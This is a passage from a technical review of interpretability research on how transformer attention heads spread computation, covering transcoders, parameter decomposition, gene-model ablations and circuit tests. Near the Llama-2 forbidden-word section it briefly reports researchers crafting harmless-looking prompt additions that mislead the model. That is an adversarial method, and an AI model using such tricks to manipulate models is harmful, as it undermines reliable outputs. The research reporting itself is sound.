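He et al. also traced each small head in Pythia back to the original heads. About half came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (Elsewhere in the paper, they give the share that spreads over several heads as about 25%.) These figures don't distinguish superposition from redundancy. The small head for "you" draws almost equally on two original heads, but both are themselves induction heads, so they may duplicate each other.

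The replacement can also match the original's output without attending the way the original does. When the researchers fixed the small heads' query and key matrices to the original ones, the unexplained variation rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. They conclude that the replacement learns something about where to attend that the original matrices don't contain. If so, the extra attention patterns might describe more clearly what the original heads do jointly, or they might only happen to fit the output. A researcher would have to intervene on the original model to find out.

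### What Anthropic's replacement layers showed

Anthropic's researchers tried a similar replacement layer before turning to simpler experiments. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues described the results in *Progress on Attention* (2025) and asked readers to treat them as preliminary. Their wide layer contained some recognisable induction heads, but the results were always somewhat messy. The layer was hard to run efficiently with many heads, there were many possible training penalties, and the researchers had no clear metric for comparing versions. They think the approach could probably work with better training. If the replacement was badly trained, its messy results are not evidence that the original layer lacks a mechanism.

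They then split the problem into six questions: whether an operation is spread over several heads in a layer, whether it is spread over several layers, whether the rule for where to attend and the choice of what to copy belong together, how many dimensions the operation needs for the rule, how many it needs for the choice, and how the attention pattern itself arises.

For the questions about heads and copied content, they built multitoken transcoders. A multitoken transcoder keeps the original heads' attention weights and learns a large set of features. Each feature has an activity $f_k(x_j)$ at every position, a direction $d_k$ in which it writes, and a number $c_{kh}$ for how much it uses each head. Its output is

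$$\text{output}_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_j \Big(\sum_h c_{kh}\, A^h_{ij}\Big) f_k(x_j).$$

The sum in brackets combines several attention maps into one, just as the multipliers in the names example do. With 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, many of the combined maps were easy to interpret. Some features attended positively to the current word and negatively to the previous one, which a single softmax cannot do.

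Jermyn and colleagues tested for superposition by training another version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked apparently unrelated words. The researchers consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition.

The comparison favours the flexible version, because a feature that can use any combination of heads can also use just one. Redundancy among heads could also produce much of the gap between the two versions. If three heads do the same job with slightly different attention weights, one flexible feature can reproduce their sum, while the version restricted to one head per feature needs three features. The messier features are harder to explain by redundancy, but the researchers judged them by inspection.

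A similar effect appears across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. Attention in both layers therefore carries much the same information, so a list of heads from only one layer would be incomplete.

By the end of this work, the researchers were more confident that attention superposition exists, across both heads and layers. In 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, wrote that they suspect some operations are spread over several heads but have no confirmed example in a real language model. These statements are compatible because average gains from a flexible method support the hypothesis in general, while a confirmed example would be a specific behaviour that makes little sense in any single head but becomes clear when a researcher examines several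 together.

### Explaining where a head attends

Multitoken transcoders take the original attention maps as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one word and not another. Anthropic's earlier method for tracing a model's computation had the same limitation because it froze the attention weights to make the influence of one feature on another linear. For a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the trace showed that the model wrote "Sally" because it had attended to the earlier "Sally". Freezing the weights removed the interesting step of how the model selected that word to attend to.

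Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restore this step with query-key attributions. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. If feature $f$ has direction $u_f$, and its strength is $a_f$ at the attending position and $b_f$ at the attended one, the attention score before the softmax is

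$$\Big(\sum_f a_f u_f\Big)^{\!\top} W_Q^\top W_K \Big(\sum_g b_g u_g\Big) = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g \; u_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_g ,$$

apart from scaling, constant terms and the part that the features leave out. Each term pairs one feature at the attending position with one at the attended position, so a researcher can rank the pairs by size. They also record how much each head contributes to a link between two features, which they call its head loading.

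In the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads combine a rule for attending to any name with a rule for attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what these heads could match at "Sally", the model began to suggest common aunts' names instead. This required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, a sign that the other heads had been compensating for the change (self-repair).

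In another case, two groups of heads check whether a statement is right. When the model reads that a banana is yellow, one group attends from the colour to "banana", and when it reads that a banana is red, the other group does. When researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one only in these heads' queries, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A short rule about matching properties predicts this change, which a list of heads does not. The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

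These cases are still selected prompts, and the method explains individual scores before the softmax. Kamath and colleagues point out that a position's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. This is a larger problem in a diffuse head. If a thousand positions each receive a thousandth of the attention, the largest feature pairs for any one of them explain very little about the head's output. The method suits heads that attend mainly to a few positions. Explaining a head that averages over many positions requires looking at its values.

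### Splitting the weights instead of the activity

Replacement layers and transcoders imitate a model with a different network. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid this by splitting the model's own weights. Their method, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, is adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD. It writes every weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

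$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top .$$

Each part is a rank-one matrix that reads along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A layer's query matrix stacks the queries of all its heads, so $u_c$ has a section for each head. A single part can therefore affect one head or all of them.

Any matrix can be decomposed this way in endless ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. A trained function estimates the importance of each part at each position in a text as a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes these values down so that few parts count as important. It also requires the model's predictions to stay almost the same when each part is multiplied by any number between $g_c$ and 1. A part with importance 0 can therefore be partly or fully removed with almost no effect on the predictions.

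The requirement covers every combination of unimportant parts, so it is much stricter than a test that removes them all at once. Suppose a decomposition contains two invented parts that write +5 and −5 in the same direction. Removing both changes nothing, so they would look unimportant in a simple ablation, but removing only one makes the output wrong by 5. VPD therefore has to count both as important, and its penalty on important parts makes it less likely to produce such pairs.

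There are far too many combinations to test them all, so during training Bushnaq and colleagues try random combinations and adversarial ones. An optimiser adjusts the adversarial combinations step by step to do as much damage as possible.

VPD found 9,972 parts in use in a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. On average, 205 of these parts were important at any position. To test how much of the model the parts captured, some were removed and the prediction loss was measured. The last column shows the point in the model's original training at which it had the same loss.

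| Parts present | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Expressing the loss as a share of training makes it look large because a model makes most of its progress early. Still, the model predicts better with random fractions of the unimportant parts than with almost none of them, so those parts must contribute something together.

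### Previous-token attention across several heads

The most relevant result for diffuse attention concerns attention to the previous word. In the model's second layer, several heads give the previous word a substantial share of their attention. Anyone looking for a fixed set of heads would call one of them the previous-token head, because it puts about 60% of its attention there.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix produce this behaviour in all of these heads. Both are important at nearly every position (96.7% and 99.8%), so neither responds to particular words. They can still favour recent words because of how the model represents position. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text, and the score then depends on the distance between them. For head $h$ and distance $\tau$, this pair of parts contributes

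$$(v_q \cdot x_i)\;\big(u_q^{h} \cdot R_\tau\, u_k^{h}\big)\;(v_k \cdot x_j),$$

where $R_\tau$ is the rotation and $u_q^h$ and $u_k^h$ are the sections of the two parts that belong to head $h$. When both parts are always active, the middle factor largely determines how the contribution changes with distance. In several heads it is largest at short distances.

These parts had sizeable weights in several heads, as most query and key parts do, which was the first sign that they crossed head boundaries. The researchers call this "weak evidence that they perform computations across multiple heads". It is weak because a query part and a key part can both have sizeable weights in a head without interacting there. For example, if the query section in some head is (2, 0) and the key section is (0, 2), both are long, but their dot product is zero, so the pair does nothing in that head without a rotation.

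Interventions provide stronger evidence. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent words, but removing any other query part from the layer had very little effect on average attention. Removing this one pair's contribution from the attention scores eliminated attention to recent words in every head that had shown it strongly or moderately.

The heads share a rule for where to attend, but they don't all copy the same thing. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' value pathways read and found little more overlap than random matrices would have, and in some cases less. They describe this pattern as weak. One possible reason for it is that several heads together can carry more information about the previous word than one head can. If that is right, removing heads one at a time would remove different pieces of information about the same word, and removing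 any single head would not reveal the shared rule.

The same query part also combines with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, at short range in some heads and at long range in another. So one operation is spread over several heads, and the same heads take part in several operations, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Previous-token attention is already visible in the individual heads, so this isn't quite the example that Luger's team hopes to find. But examining the heads individually doesn't reveal that the same pair of parts produces this attention in all of them.

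Some of the parts VPD finds are mostly in one head. For example, one query part responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and works with key parts for "it" and "there" to detect phrases like "there is". Its weights are mostly in one head, with a smaller share in another and almost none elsewhere. Studying that head alone would have revealed most of this mechanism.

### Directions within a single head

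Other researchers keep the heads but divide each one into directions by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of orthogonal rank-one parts. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) did this for GPT-2 small and learned which directions the model needed for each task. On the indirect-object task, suppressing about 91% of the directions lowered accuracy from 79% to 70%. In one of the known name-mover heads, one direction separates people from actions, another responds to names, and a third responds to the first word of the text. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to match meaningful operations.

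In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) use singular directions to trace the signals that make a head attend to a particular word. They count a signal as interpretable if a short description fits its strongest examples better than it fits random text. On the indirect-object task, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small met this criterion, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. In versions of the task in four languages, the models reused many of the same heads, but the signals between them often differed by language. A fixed set of heads can therefore be correct for all four languages and still leave out differences in how the model solves the task.

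### Whether a flexible method would find parts anywhere

All these methods may create the structure they report. Singular value decomposition produces neat directions for any matrix, including a random one. A replacement layer with eight times as many weights as the original can fit many patterns, and researchers train it to use few units at a time, so sparse results are expected. A language model can write a plausible label for many loose collections of examples. Applying each method to random networks would measure how much structure it finds when training has produced none.

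VPD is better protected than the other methods against finding structure that isn't in the model. Its parts have to add up to the model's weights, apart from a small remainder, so it can't introduce attention patterns that the model doesn't compute. The number of parts it uses also seems to depend more on the model than on the method's capacity. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed about the same. In the transcoders they compared it with, which imitate feed-forward layers, the number of features kept growing as broad features split into narrower ones.

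The adversarial test is the most demanding defence, and the published decomposition passes only a mild version of it. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of parts that VPD classes as unimportant, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 nats. At that level, the altered model gives the original's predictions a little under half their former probability, on a geometric average. The divergence rose to 3.8 nats after 80 steps and to 25 after 160, which is a complete breakdown. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can therefore still destroy the model's performance. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. That may be true, but there is no agreed standard for how much robustness would show that the parts are real.

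They also used their understanding of the parts to edit the model by hand, which changed how it predicts emoticons in a foreseeable way. This is a different kind of evidence, because the training procedure never rewarded the decomposition for allowing such edits. A part that was only an artifact of the method could easily fail this test. But the edit is a proof of concept on one narrow behaviour, and it is much stronger evidence for the parts involved than for the thousands of others.

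A faithful decomposition can still be long. Each part takes 1,536 numbers to describe if it comes from an attention matrix in this model, and 3,840 if it comes from a feed-forward matrix. The 9,972 parts therefore take at least 15 million numbers, and possibly more than the 28 million weights they describe. Lorsa's replacement layers take eight times as many numbers as the originals. Both methods can describe what happens at one position in one text with a few hundred parts or fewer, but neither gives a short description of the whole model.

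The second layer's attention in the VPD model comes closer. It uses only 15 query parts and 48 key parts, which together take about 8% as many numbers as the query and key matrices. The value and output matrices need 323 parts, which take about 42% as many numbers as the matrices themselves. This layer has the fewest parts of the four, so it probably makes the method look better than the other layers would. Still, describing where this layer's six heads attend takes far fewer numbers than describing what they copy.

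## Searches that found no mechanism

Some researchers have looked for a mechanism in a trained transformer and reported finding none. The strength of this evidence depends on what they measured and whether their interventions could have changed that measurement. The most extensive example comes from biology.

### Gene regulation in 324 heads

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers that process genes instead of words. Each was trained on the gene activity of roughly 30 million single cells. Geneformer receives a cell's genes in order of activity, while scGPT also receives each gene's activity level.

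Some biologists have tried to use attention weights to infer which genes regulate which others. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this approach against experiments that turned down one gene at a time in a leukaemia cell line and recorded which other genes changed in activity.

For each of 280 such experiments, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 other genes by the attention weights linking them to the gene that had been turned down. The score is the probability that a gene that responded ranks above one that did not, averaged over the experiments, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Attention in Geneformer's layer 13, which Kendiukhov had selected in advance using brain data, scored 0.704, while the ordinary correlation between two genes' activity scored 0.703.

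Kendiukhov next tested whether particular heads produce the score. The version of Geneformer tested has 18 layers with 18 heads each. Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well their attention picks out known pairs of regulator and target, and called the top ones "regulatory" heads. The best five scored between 0.70 and 0.75, compared with an average of 0.58. The table shows what happened to the main score of 0.704 when the model was altered.

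| Intervention | Size of change in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Remove top 5 regulatory heads | 0.0002 | 0.24 |
| Remove top 10 | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| Remove top 50 | 0.0021 | 0.10 |
| Remove 20 random heads | 0.0071 | below $10^{-8}$ |
| Remove 50 random heads | 0.0002 | 0.35 |
| Flatten attention in top 5 regulatory heads | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| Flatten attention in top 10 | 0.0002 | 0.052 |
| Remove all 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 | none given |
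| Remove feed-forward layer 15 | 0.0000 | none given |
| Remove feed-forward layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 | none given |
| Remove feed-forward layer 8 | 0.0053 | below $10^{-4}$ |

Removing 50 regulatory heads, 15% of the total, lowered the score only to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones, that the signal is spread redundantly over the network, and that the computation "appears to reside in the value/FFN [feed-forward network] pathway".

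The comparison with random heads is weak, because removing 50 random heads had almost no effect. Three other random sets lowered the score by 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.0028, so the result depends heavily on which heads are in the set. A set matched for attention entropy lowered it by 0.0042. All of these effects are small, and even the drop to 0.697 is only about 3.5% of the gap between 0.704 and the score expected from guessing.

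### Interventions that came too late

The table contains exact zeros because the score comes from attention weights, not from Geneformer's predictions, and a layer's attention weights depend only on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. If the score uses attention in layer 13, removing the heads in layer 14 cannot change it, and neither can removing the feed-forward part of layer 13 or of any later layer.

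Kendiukhov does not state which layer supplied the scores in the ablation experiments, but several results suggest it was layer 13. The baseline of 0.704 equals layer 13's score, whereas layer 15 scored 0.743. Removing feed-forward layer 8 changed the score, so the attention weights must come from a later layer. Removing feed-forward layers 13 to 15 changed nothing, so the weights should come from layer 13 at the latest. The missing p-values are also consistent with this, because the statistical test cannot run if all 280 differences are zero.

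A second ranking multiplied each head's score by its layer's score, which favours late layers. Removing its top five or top ten heads also produced a change of exactly zero with no p-value, which suggests that these heads, too, came after the point where the score was read.

Kendiukhov checked that the interventions had altered the model's internal vectors. Removing feed-forward layers 13 to 15 altered them the most of the six interventions checked. But this check includes vectors and outputs that come after the intervention, so it cannot show that the intervention could affect the score.

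The same check suggests that the regulatory heads matter to the model. Flattening attention in the top ten moved Geneformer's output scores 23 times as far as flattening it in ten random heads. Some of that difference may arise because a late head's effect has fewer layers in which to fade. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that these heads are less important than random ones.

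These experiments therefore don't support the conclusion that the computation is in the value and feed-forward pathway. If an unchanged score after removing heads were evidence against the heads, an unchanged score after removing feed-forward layers would be evidence against those layers too. Removing a head also removes its value pathway, and this made little difference. Layer 8 was the only feed-forward layer tested on its own that came early enough to matter. The direction of its effect is unclear, because Kendiukhov describes a fall, but the sign in the table of statistical tests indicates a rise if it is read the same way as for the head removals.

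The ablations show that one layer's attention map changes little when a modest number of earlier heads are removed. Studies of the indirect-object task and of copying instead measured the model's answers, which every layer could affect. A comparable test of Geneformer would have to score its final predictions. Kendiukhov ran no ablations on scGPT, which has no built-in way to switch off single heads.

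### A score that needs no interaction between genes

Ranking genes by how much their activity varies from cell to cell is much simpler than using attention and does better at this task, scoring 0.881. Average activity and the share of cells in which a gene shows no activity also do better than attention. All three simple measures score between 0.81 and 0.88.

This method ranks each gene by its own variance, so the list is nearly the same whichever gene the biologists turned down. It works if some genes respond to almost any disturbance. Suppose three genes out of ten respond in most experiments and also vary the most. A list with those three at the top will score well in those experiments, although it contains no information about what regulates them.

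To test whether attention adds information that variance lacks, Kendiukhov trained classifiers on 559,720 pairs of genes. A classifier using only the three single-gene measures scored 0.895. Adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. With so many pairs, the test would almost certainly have detected an improvement of 0.005. Attention also added almost nothing when the classifier had to predict for genes it had not seen in training, or when Kendiukhov used a classifier that can represent interactions between its inputs.

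The pattern held in a second cell line, from the retina. Attention scored 0.747 there, clearly higher than correlation at 0.658, but variance alone scored 0.866. Adding attention to the single-gene measures raised their score of 0.942 by only 0.0001.

Attention weights in Geneformer carry some biological information. In layer 15 they pick out known pairs of regulator and target with a score of 0.750, and the earliest layer is best at finding proteins that physically interact. The link with known regulation remains almost as strong after Kendiukhov controls for how closely the two genes' activity is correlated. Controlling for single-gene properties has a much larger effect, reducing the score for known pairs in layer 13 from 0.66 to 0.54. Much of the apparent relation between two genes in this layer therefore seems to come from the properties of each gene alone.

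Averaging attention weights over cells could also hide a real relation. If a regulator acts in only a tenth of the cells, about a tenth of the signal remains. Kendiukhov tested this on brain tissue by grouping similar cells before combining their scores. Grouping raised the score for known pairs in layer 8 from 0.529 to 0.590, but the score in layer 13 stayed at 0.694, so averaging is unlikely to explain the result for layer 13.

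### A test of the value vectors

To look for regulation in the value pathway, Kendiukhov compared the vectors that genes receive through attention. For a single head, let $r_i$ be the weighted sum of value vectors at gene $i$. The score for a pair of genes is the cosine similarity of their sums,

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\lVert r_i\rVert\,\lVert r_j\rVert} ,$$

averaged over the heads in a layer and over 2,000 cells. Attention, correlation and variance were scored again on the 269 experiments that this analysis could use.

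| Measure | Predicting which genes respond | Finding known regulator–target pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Value-weighted similarity, best layer | 0.587 | 0.606 |
| Attention weights, best layer | 0.787 | 0.718 |
| Correlation | 0.706 | 0.638 |
| Variance | 0.887 | not reported |

The value-weighted measure did worse than attention alone in every layer. Adding it to the single-gene measures lowered their score from 0.865 to 0.856. Kendiukhov concludes that no simple score derived from attention can recover the computation, whether or not it includes the values.

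That conclusion is too broad, because this measure would miss the kind of mechanism that diffuse attention makes possible. If a head attends equally to every gene in the cell, each gene receives the same average, so all the vectors $r_i$ are identical and every pair has a similarity of 1. The measure then cannot rank the genes, even if the average contains an exact and useful count, as it does for the bracket counter. As Kendiukhov recognises, the measure shows whether two genes receive similar mixtures of information, not whether one sends information to the other.

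The corrected score that Kobayashi and colleagues used for BERT would have measured more directly what passes from one gene to another, and it can differ between pairs even when attention is uniform. Changing one gene's value vector and observing the effect on predictions for other genes would be better still.

### Three readings of the Geneformer result

The computation might happen in value vectors and feed-forward layers, be spread over the network, or be absent because this measure doesn't require it. Most of the further evidence comes from Kendiukhov's later papers, and no independent group seems to have repeated the ablations.

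*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives some support to the idea that Geneformer has a mechanism that head-level tests miss. A sparse autoencoder split the layer 11 residual stream into features, many of which were most active on genes with a shared biological role. Removing one of 50 selected features typically changed the model's output 2.36 times as much for genes with that feature's associated role as for other genes. For the most selective feature, the ratio was 114.5.

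Kendiukhov contrasts this with the failed head ablations and infers that Geneformer computes with directions in the residual stream, not with identifiable heads. However, the feature test measured changes in the model's output, while the head test measured attention weights that many of the interventions could not affect. Part of the selectivity is also built into the feature test, because a feature's biological label comes from the genes on which it is most active, and removing the feature directly changes the vectors only at positions where it is active. The same test on scGPT found no selectivity, with a median ratio of 0.98, although Kendiukhov had to run that model with artificial activity levels.

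*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) supports the view that computation is widely spread. Removing one feature at layer 5 of Geneformer noticeably changed an average of 343 features in the three later layers examined. The effect of removing two features together was about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and for three features it was about 59%. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that deepens as more features are removed.

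The redundancy among Geneformer's features doesn't explain why removing heads changed the score so little. If heads backed each other up, removing them together would have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Geneformer's features each have a clear effect alone, but the effects overlap, so their joint effect is smaller than the sum. A group of features from two different biological processes overlapped about as much as groups from a single process, at 56%, so the overlap may not even reflect a shared function. The finding does show that effects spread widely through Geneformer.

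The best-supported reading is that there may be no mechanism to find on this measure. Single-gene properties predict the responses better than attention does, and attention adds no predictive power to them. Features in the residual stream also provide little evidence of a mechanism. Of 100 genes whose expression biologists reduced, 92 changed at least one feature in layer 11, but Kendiukhov found that the changed features matched the regulator's known targets for only three of the 48 regulators among them. Training the autoencoder on a wider range of tissues raised this to five, adding some regulators and losing others. The test is fairly insensitive, since an average of only 2.5 features changed per gene and the database of known targets is incomplete.

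This reading concerns gene regulation, and Geneformer may well have mechanisms for the task it was trained on, predicting genes from the rest of the cell. Kendiukhov also points out that the results cover particular components, not everything the model can do, and that the pipeline lacks a decisive positive control.

Kendiukhov (2026) got a different answer in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* by looking for blood-cell development instead of gene regulation. Tables taken from scGPT's attention heads, combined with a small trained layer, placed blood cells in an order that matched their known stages of development better than standard methods did (a rank correlation of 0.439, compared with 0.331 for the next best). A single head could replace the original combination of heads without a significant loss.

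This is not yet evidence of a one-head mechanism. An automated search had tried dozens of biological hypotheses before this one succeeded, and the trained layer learned from known developmental distances. Kendiukhov also did not remove the head from scGPT to test whether the model relies on it. It is also unclear whether the information is in the head's attention or its values. Kendiukhov describes the table as the head's value matrix, but in a model with eight heads and 512-dimensional vectors, that matrix would normally be 512 by 64. The table is 1,200 by 1,200, which fits a map between 1,200 genes much better.

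### Memorising arbitrary pairs

A researcher found no clear structure even in a much smaller model, where the whole computation could be inspected. The model was a one-layer transformer with three attention heads and no feed-forward layer, and it had to memorise which of five tokens follows each of the 25 possible pairs of tokens. The answers followed no rule, so the researcher asked whether different heads would handle different pairs.

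The researcher set up the model so that each token's vector lies on a circle. A pair of tokens is then a pair of angles, so a flat plot can show the model's answer for every pair. The regions for the five answers had intricate boundaries, mostly because of the attention patterns. Each head weights the two tokens by a fairly short trigonometric formula, but the researcher could see no simple rule for the answers once the value and output matrices had transformed the results and the model had added the three heads' outputs.

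Removing all but one head did not reveal separate roles for the three heads. The researcher also varied the heads' contributions gradually, because a head trained alongside two others may fail on its own for reasons unrelated to its role. Overall accuracy was highest when all three contributed equally, as in training. For individual answers, sometimes one head was mainly responsible, sometimes two were needed together, and sometimes there was no pattern. These results changed with the starting weights.

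The researcher then trained the heads one after another so that each could learn what the earlier ones had missed, but this worked less well than training them together. Adler's capacity argument shows how a layer can store different relations in different heads, but training did not produce that arrangement here. Nothing in training keeps the heads separate if mixing them gives better answers.

This is stronger evidence that a mechanism is absent than the Geneformer study provides, because the model is tiny and its behaviour is fully visible. The task is also one for which nobody should expect a neat procedure. A table of 25 answers describes the task completely, but it doesn't predict the effect of halving one head's output. The researcher found no way to predict that effect that was much simpler than the weights. All the experiments treated the three heads as the units, so a different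 choice of units might still reveal some order.

### A forbidden word in Llama-2

Researchers studying Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, also claimed that a behaviour has no simple explanation. They studied prompts that forbid a word and then ask a factual question whose answer is that word. Forbidding the right answer reduced the odds that the model would give it by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong answer.

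The researchers worked backwards from the final vector of the seven-billion-parameter chat model and found that 28 heads and seven feed-forward layers, 35 of the 1,057 components that contribute to that vector, accounted for the suppression. The heads differed both in where they attended and in what they wrote. Some of the most important heads lowered the score of whatever they attended to, but did not reliably attend to the forbidden word. The researchers used this weakness to construct prompts with harmless-looking additions that made the model give a wrong answer.

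They suggested that the behaviour might be computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict it by any method much shorter than running the model. They argued that a faithful explanation would have to account for all of these odd failures, which no short explanation seemed likely to do.

A reader objected that the misleading prompts were evidence of a partial mechanism, because the researchers had used what they learned about the heads' attention to design a prompt and had correctly predicted that the model would fail on it. The researchers agreed that their analysis predicts some aspects of the behaviour. But the prompts worked only some of the time, and the researchers doubted that even 100 pages would be enough to state a rule covering every case.

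The two sides were therefore using different standards. Here, a short description that predicts the results of most interventions still counts as a mechanism, provided that someone has measured how often it fails. The researchers did not yet have such a description. They did not examine the seven feed-forward layers, and they stopped when a complete account looked out of reach. Their results show that the suppression is untidy, but they are weak evidence that it cannot be reduced to a short description.

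The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 had 34 suppressing components, almost the same number as the smaller version, but the researchers could not find a prompt that misled it in the same way. They had less opportunity to search because the larger model was harder to run. The larger model may use a more orderly procedure with about as many components, in which case the number of components is a poor guide to whether a simple explanation exists.

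## Tests that separate a hidden mechanism from none

A search can fail because the mechanism is hidden or because none exists. To tell which, researchers need experiments that would give different results in the two cases. Five tests are useful, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work, because a failure there can make the rest pointless.

### Five tests in order

The first test is to change the part of the input that should determine the answer and check that the answer changes. In the memory-lookup posts, flipping the addressed bit changed the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model isn't doing the task and there is nothing to explain. All four hypotheses predict a change, so passing this test favours none of them.

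The next test runs the model on two inputs and, inside its attention heads, combines either input's attention weights with the other's value vectors. The result depends on how the two inputs differ. Suppose each input has two positions, one of which holds a name. The value is +1 for Mary, −1 for John and 0 for any other word. A lookup head gives the name 0.9 of its attention wherever it is, and an averaging head always attends equally to both positions.

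| Second text | What is swapped in | Lookup head's output | Averaging head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original: Mary in position 1) | nothing | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| John in position 1 | values | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| John in position 1 | weights | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Mary in position 2 | values | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mary in position 2 | weights | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Moving the name shows that the lookup head needs the right attention weights as well as the right values. Changing the name makes only the values appear to matter in either head. Researchers therefore need both kinds of prompt pair, so Gao and Gao swapped labels in one experiment and sentences in another.

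A well-chosen pair of texts can also show whether attention passes on the final answer or only information needed to find it. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a small language model whose modules communicate only through a shared channel. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. In one text, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In another, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. He and Wu take the first module's message from the second text, insert it while the model processes the first text, and ask where the football is. If the model ignores the message, it should answer "room". If the message already contains the answer, the answer should be "kitchen". If the message only identifies Bill and the receiving module then finds his location, the answer should be "hospital".

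The model gave the third kind of answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without the swap. He and Wu first checked the method on networks built to work in one of the two ways, and it was right in all 4,096 cases. In a variant with a second route between the modules, the channel looked almost unnecessary when it was set to zero, but the swap still showed that the model used it. In an ordinary transformer, the same design could distinguish a head that passes on an answer from one that supplies input to the feed-forward layers.

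The researcher then tests whether a small set of heads is sufficient on new inputs, and compares it with random sets of the same size from the same layers. Next, the researcher uses the proposed mechanism to predict the results of interventions that were not used to find it. The last test weighs the accuracy of those predictions against the length of the mechanism's description.

| Test | A few heads, through their values | Many heads | Feed-forward layers | No mechanism |
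|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the relevant input | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Swap values, keep weights | Answer follows a swap in a few heads | Answer follows only if the swap covers many heads | Answer follows a broad swap, and patching feed-forward outputs also moves it | Answer changes, but partial swaps follow no short rule |
| Swap weights, keep values | Little change | Large change if the heads select, little if they average | Little change | No short rule |
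| Keep a small head set, compare with matched random sets | Clearly better than random | Little better than random | Little better than random | Little better than random |
| Predict new interventions | A rule about a few heads succeeds | A rule about shared directions or a common role succeeds | A rule about feed-forward features succeeds | Every short rule fails |
| Compare length with accuracy | A short list of heads is accurate | Long as an arbitrary list of heads, short in other terms | Short if averages replace the attention weights | Accuracy improves only as the description approaches the length of the weights |

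Only the tests in the last two rows reliably separate a mechanism spread over many heads from no mechanism. A study that stops after testing sets of heads cannot distinguish the two.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned common claims about circuits into statistical tests. They applied the tests to four circuits discovered in trained transformers and two compiled directly into a transformer's weights. Each circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers.

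The sufficiency test from Shi and colleagues draws 100 random circuits and counts how many reproduce the model's behaviour less faithfully than the proposed one. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 before we can claim with 95% confidence that it beats at least 90% of random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small passed even against random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so their success was not luck. However, the test controls only the size of the random circuits, not which layers they use, so a circuit could do well because it uses layers that matter for almost any task.

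Three stricter tests check whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it leaves nothing related to the task, and whether every connection in it is needed. The compiled circuits passed all three. A circuit for copying repeated text passed the last two, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the last. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, without making either circuit less faithful.

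In the first two of these strict tests, a circuit passes if the researchers fail to detect a difference or a remaining connection to the task. An insensitive test would therefore pass too many circuits, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens. The removal results also depend on what replaces the model's internal values. When the researchers used values from a similar prompt, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. This odd result disappeared when they used zeros instead.

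### Why finding a fit is not enough

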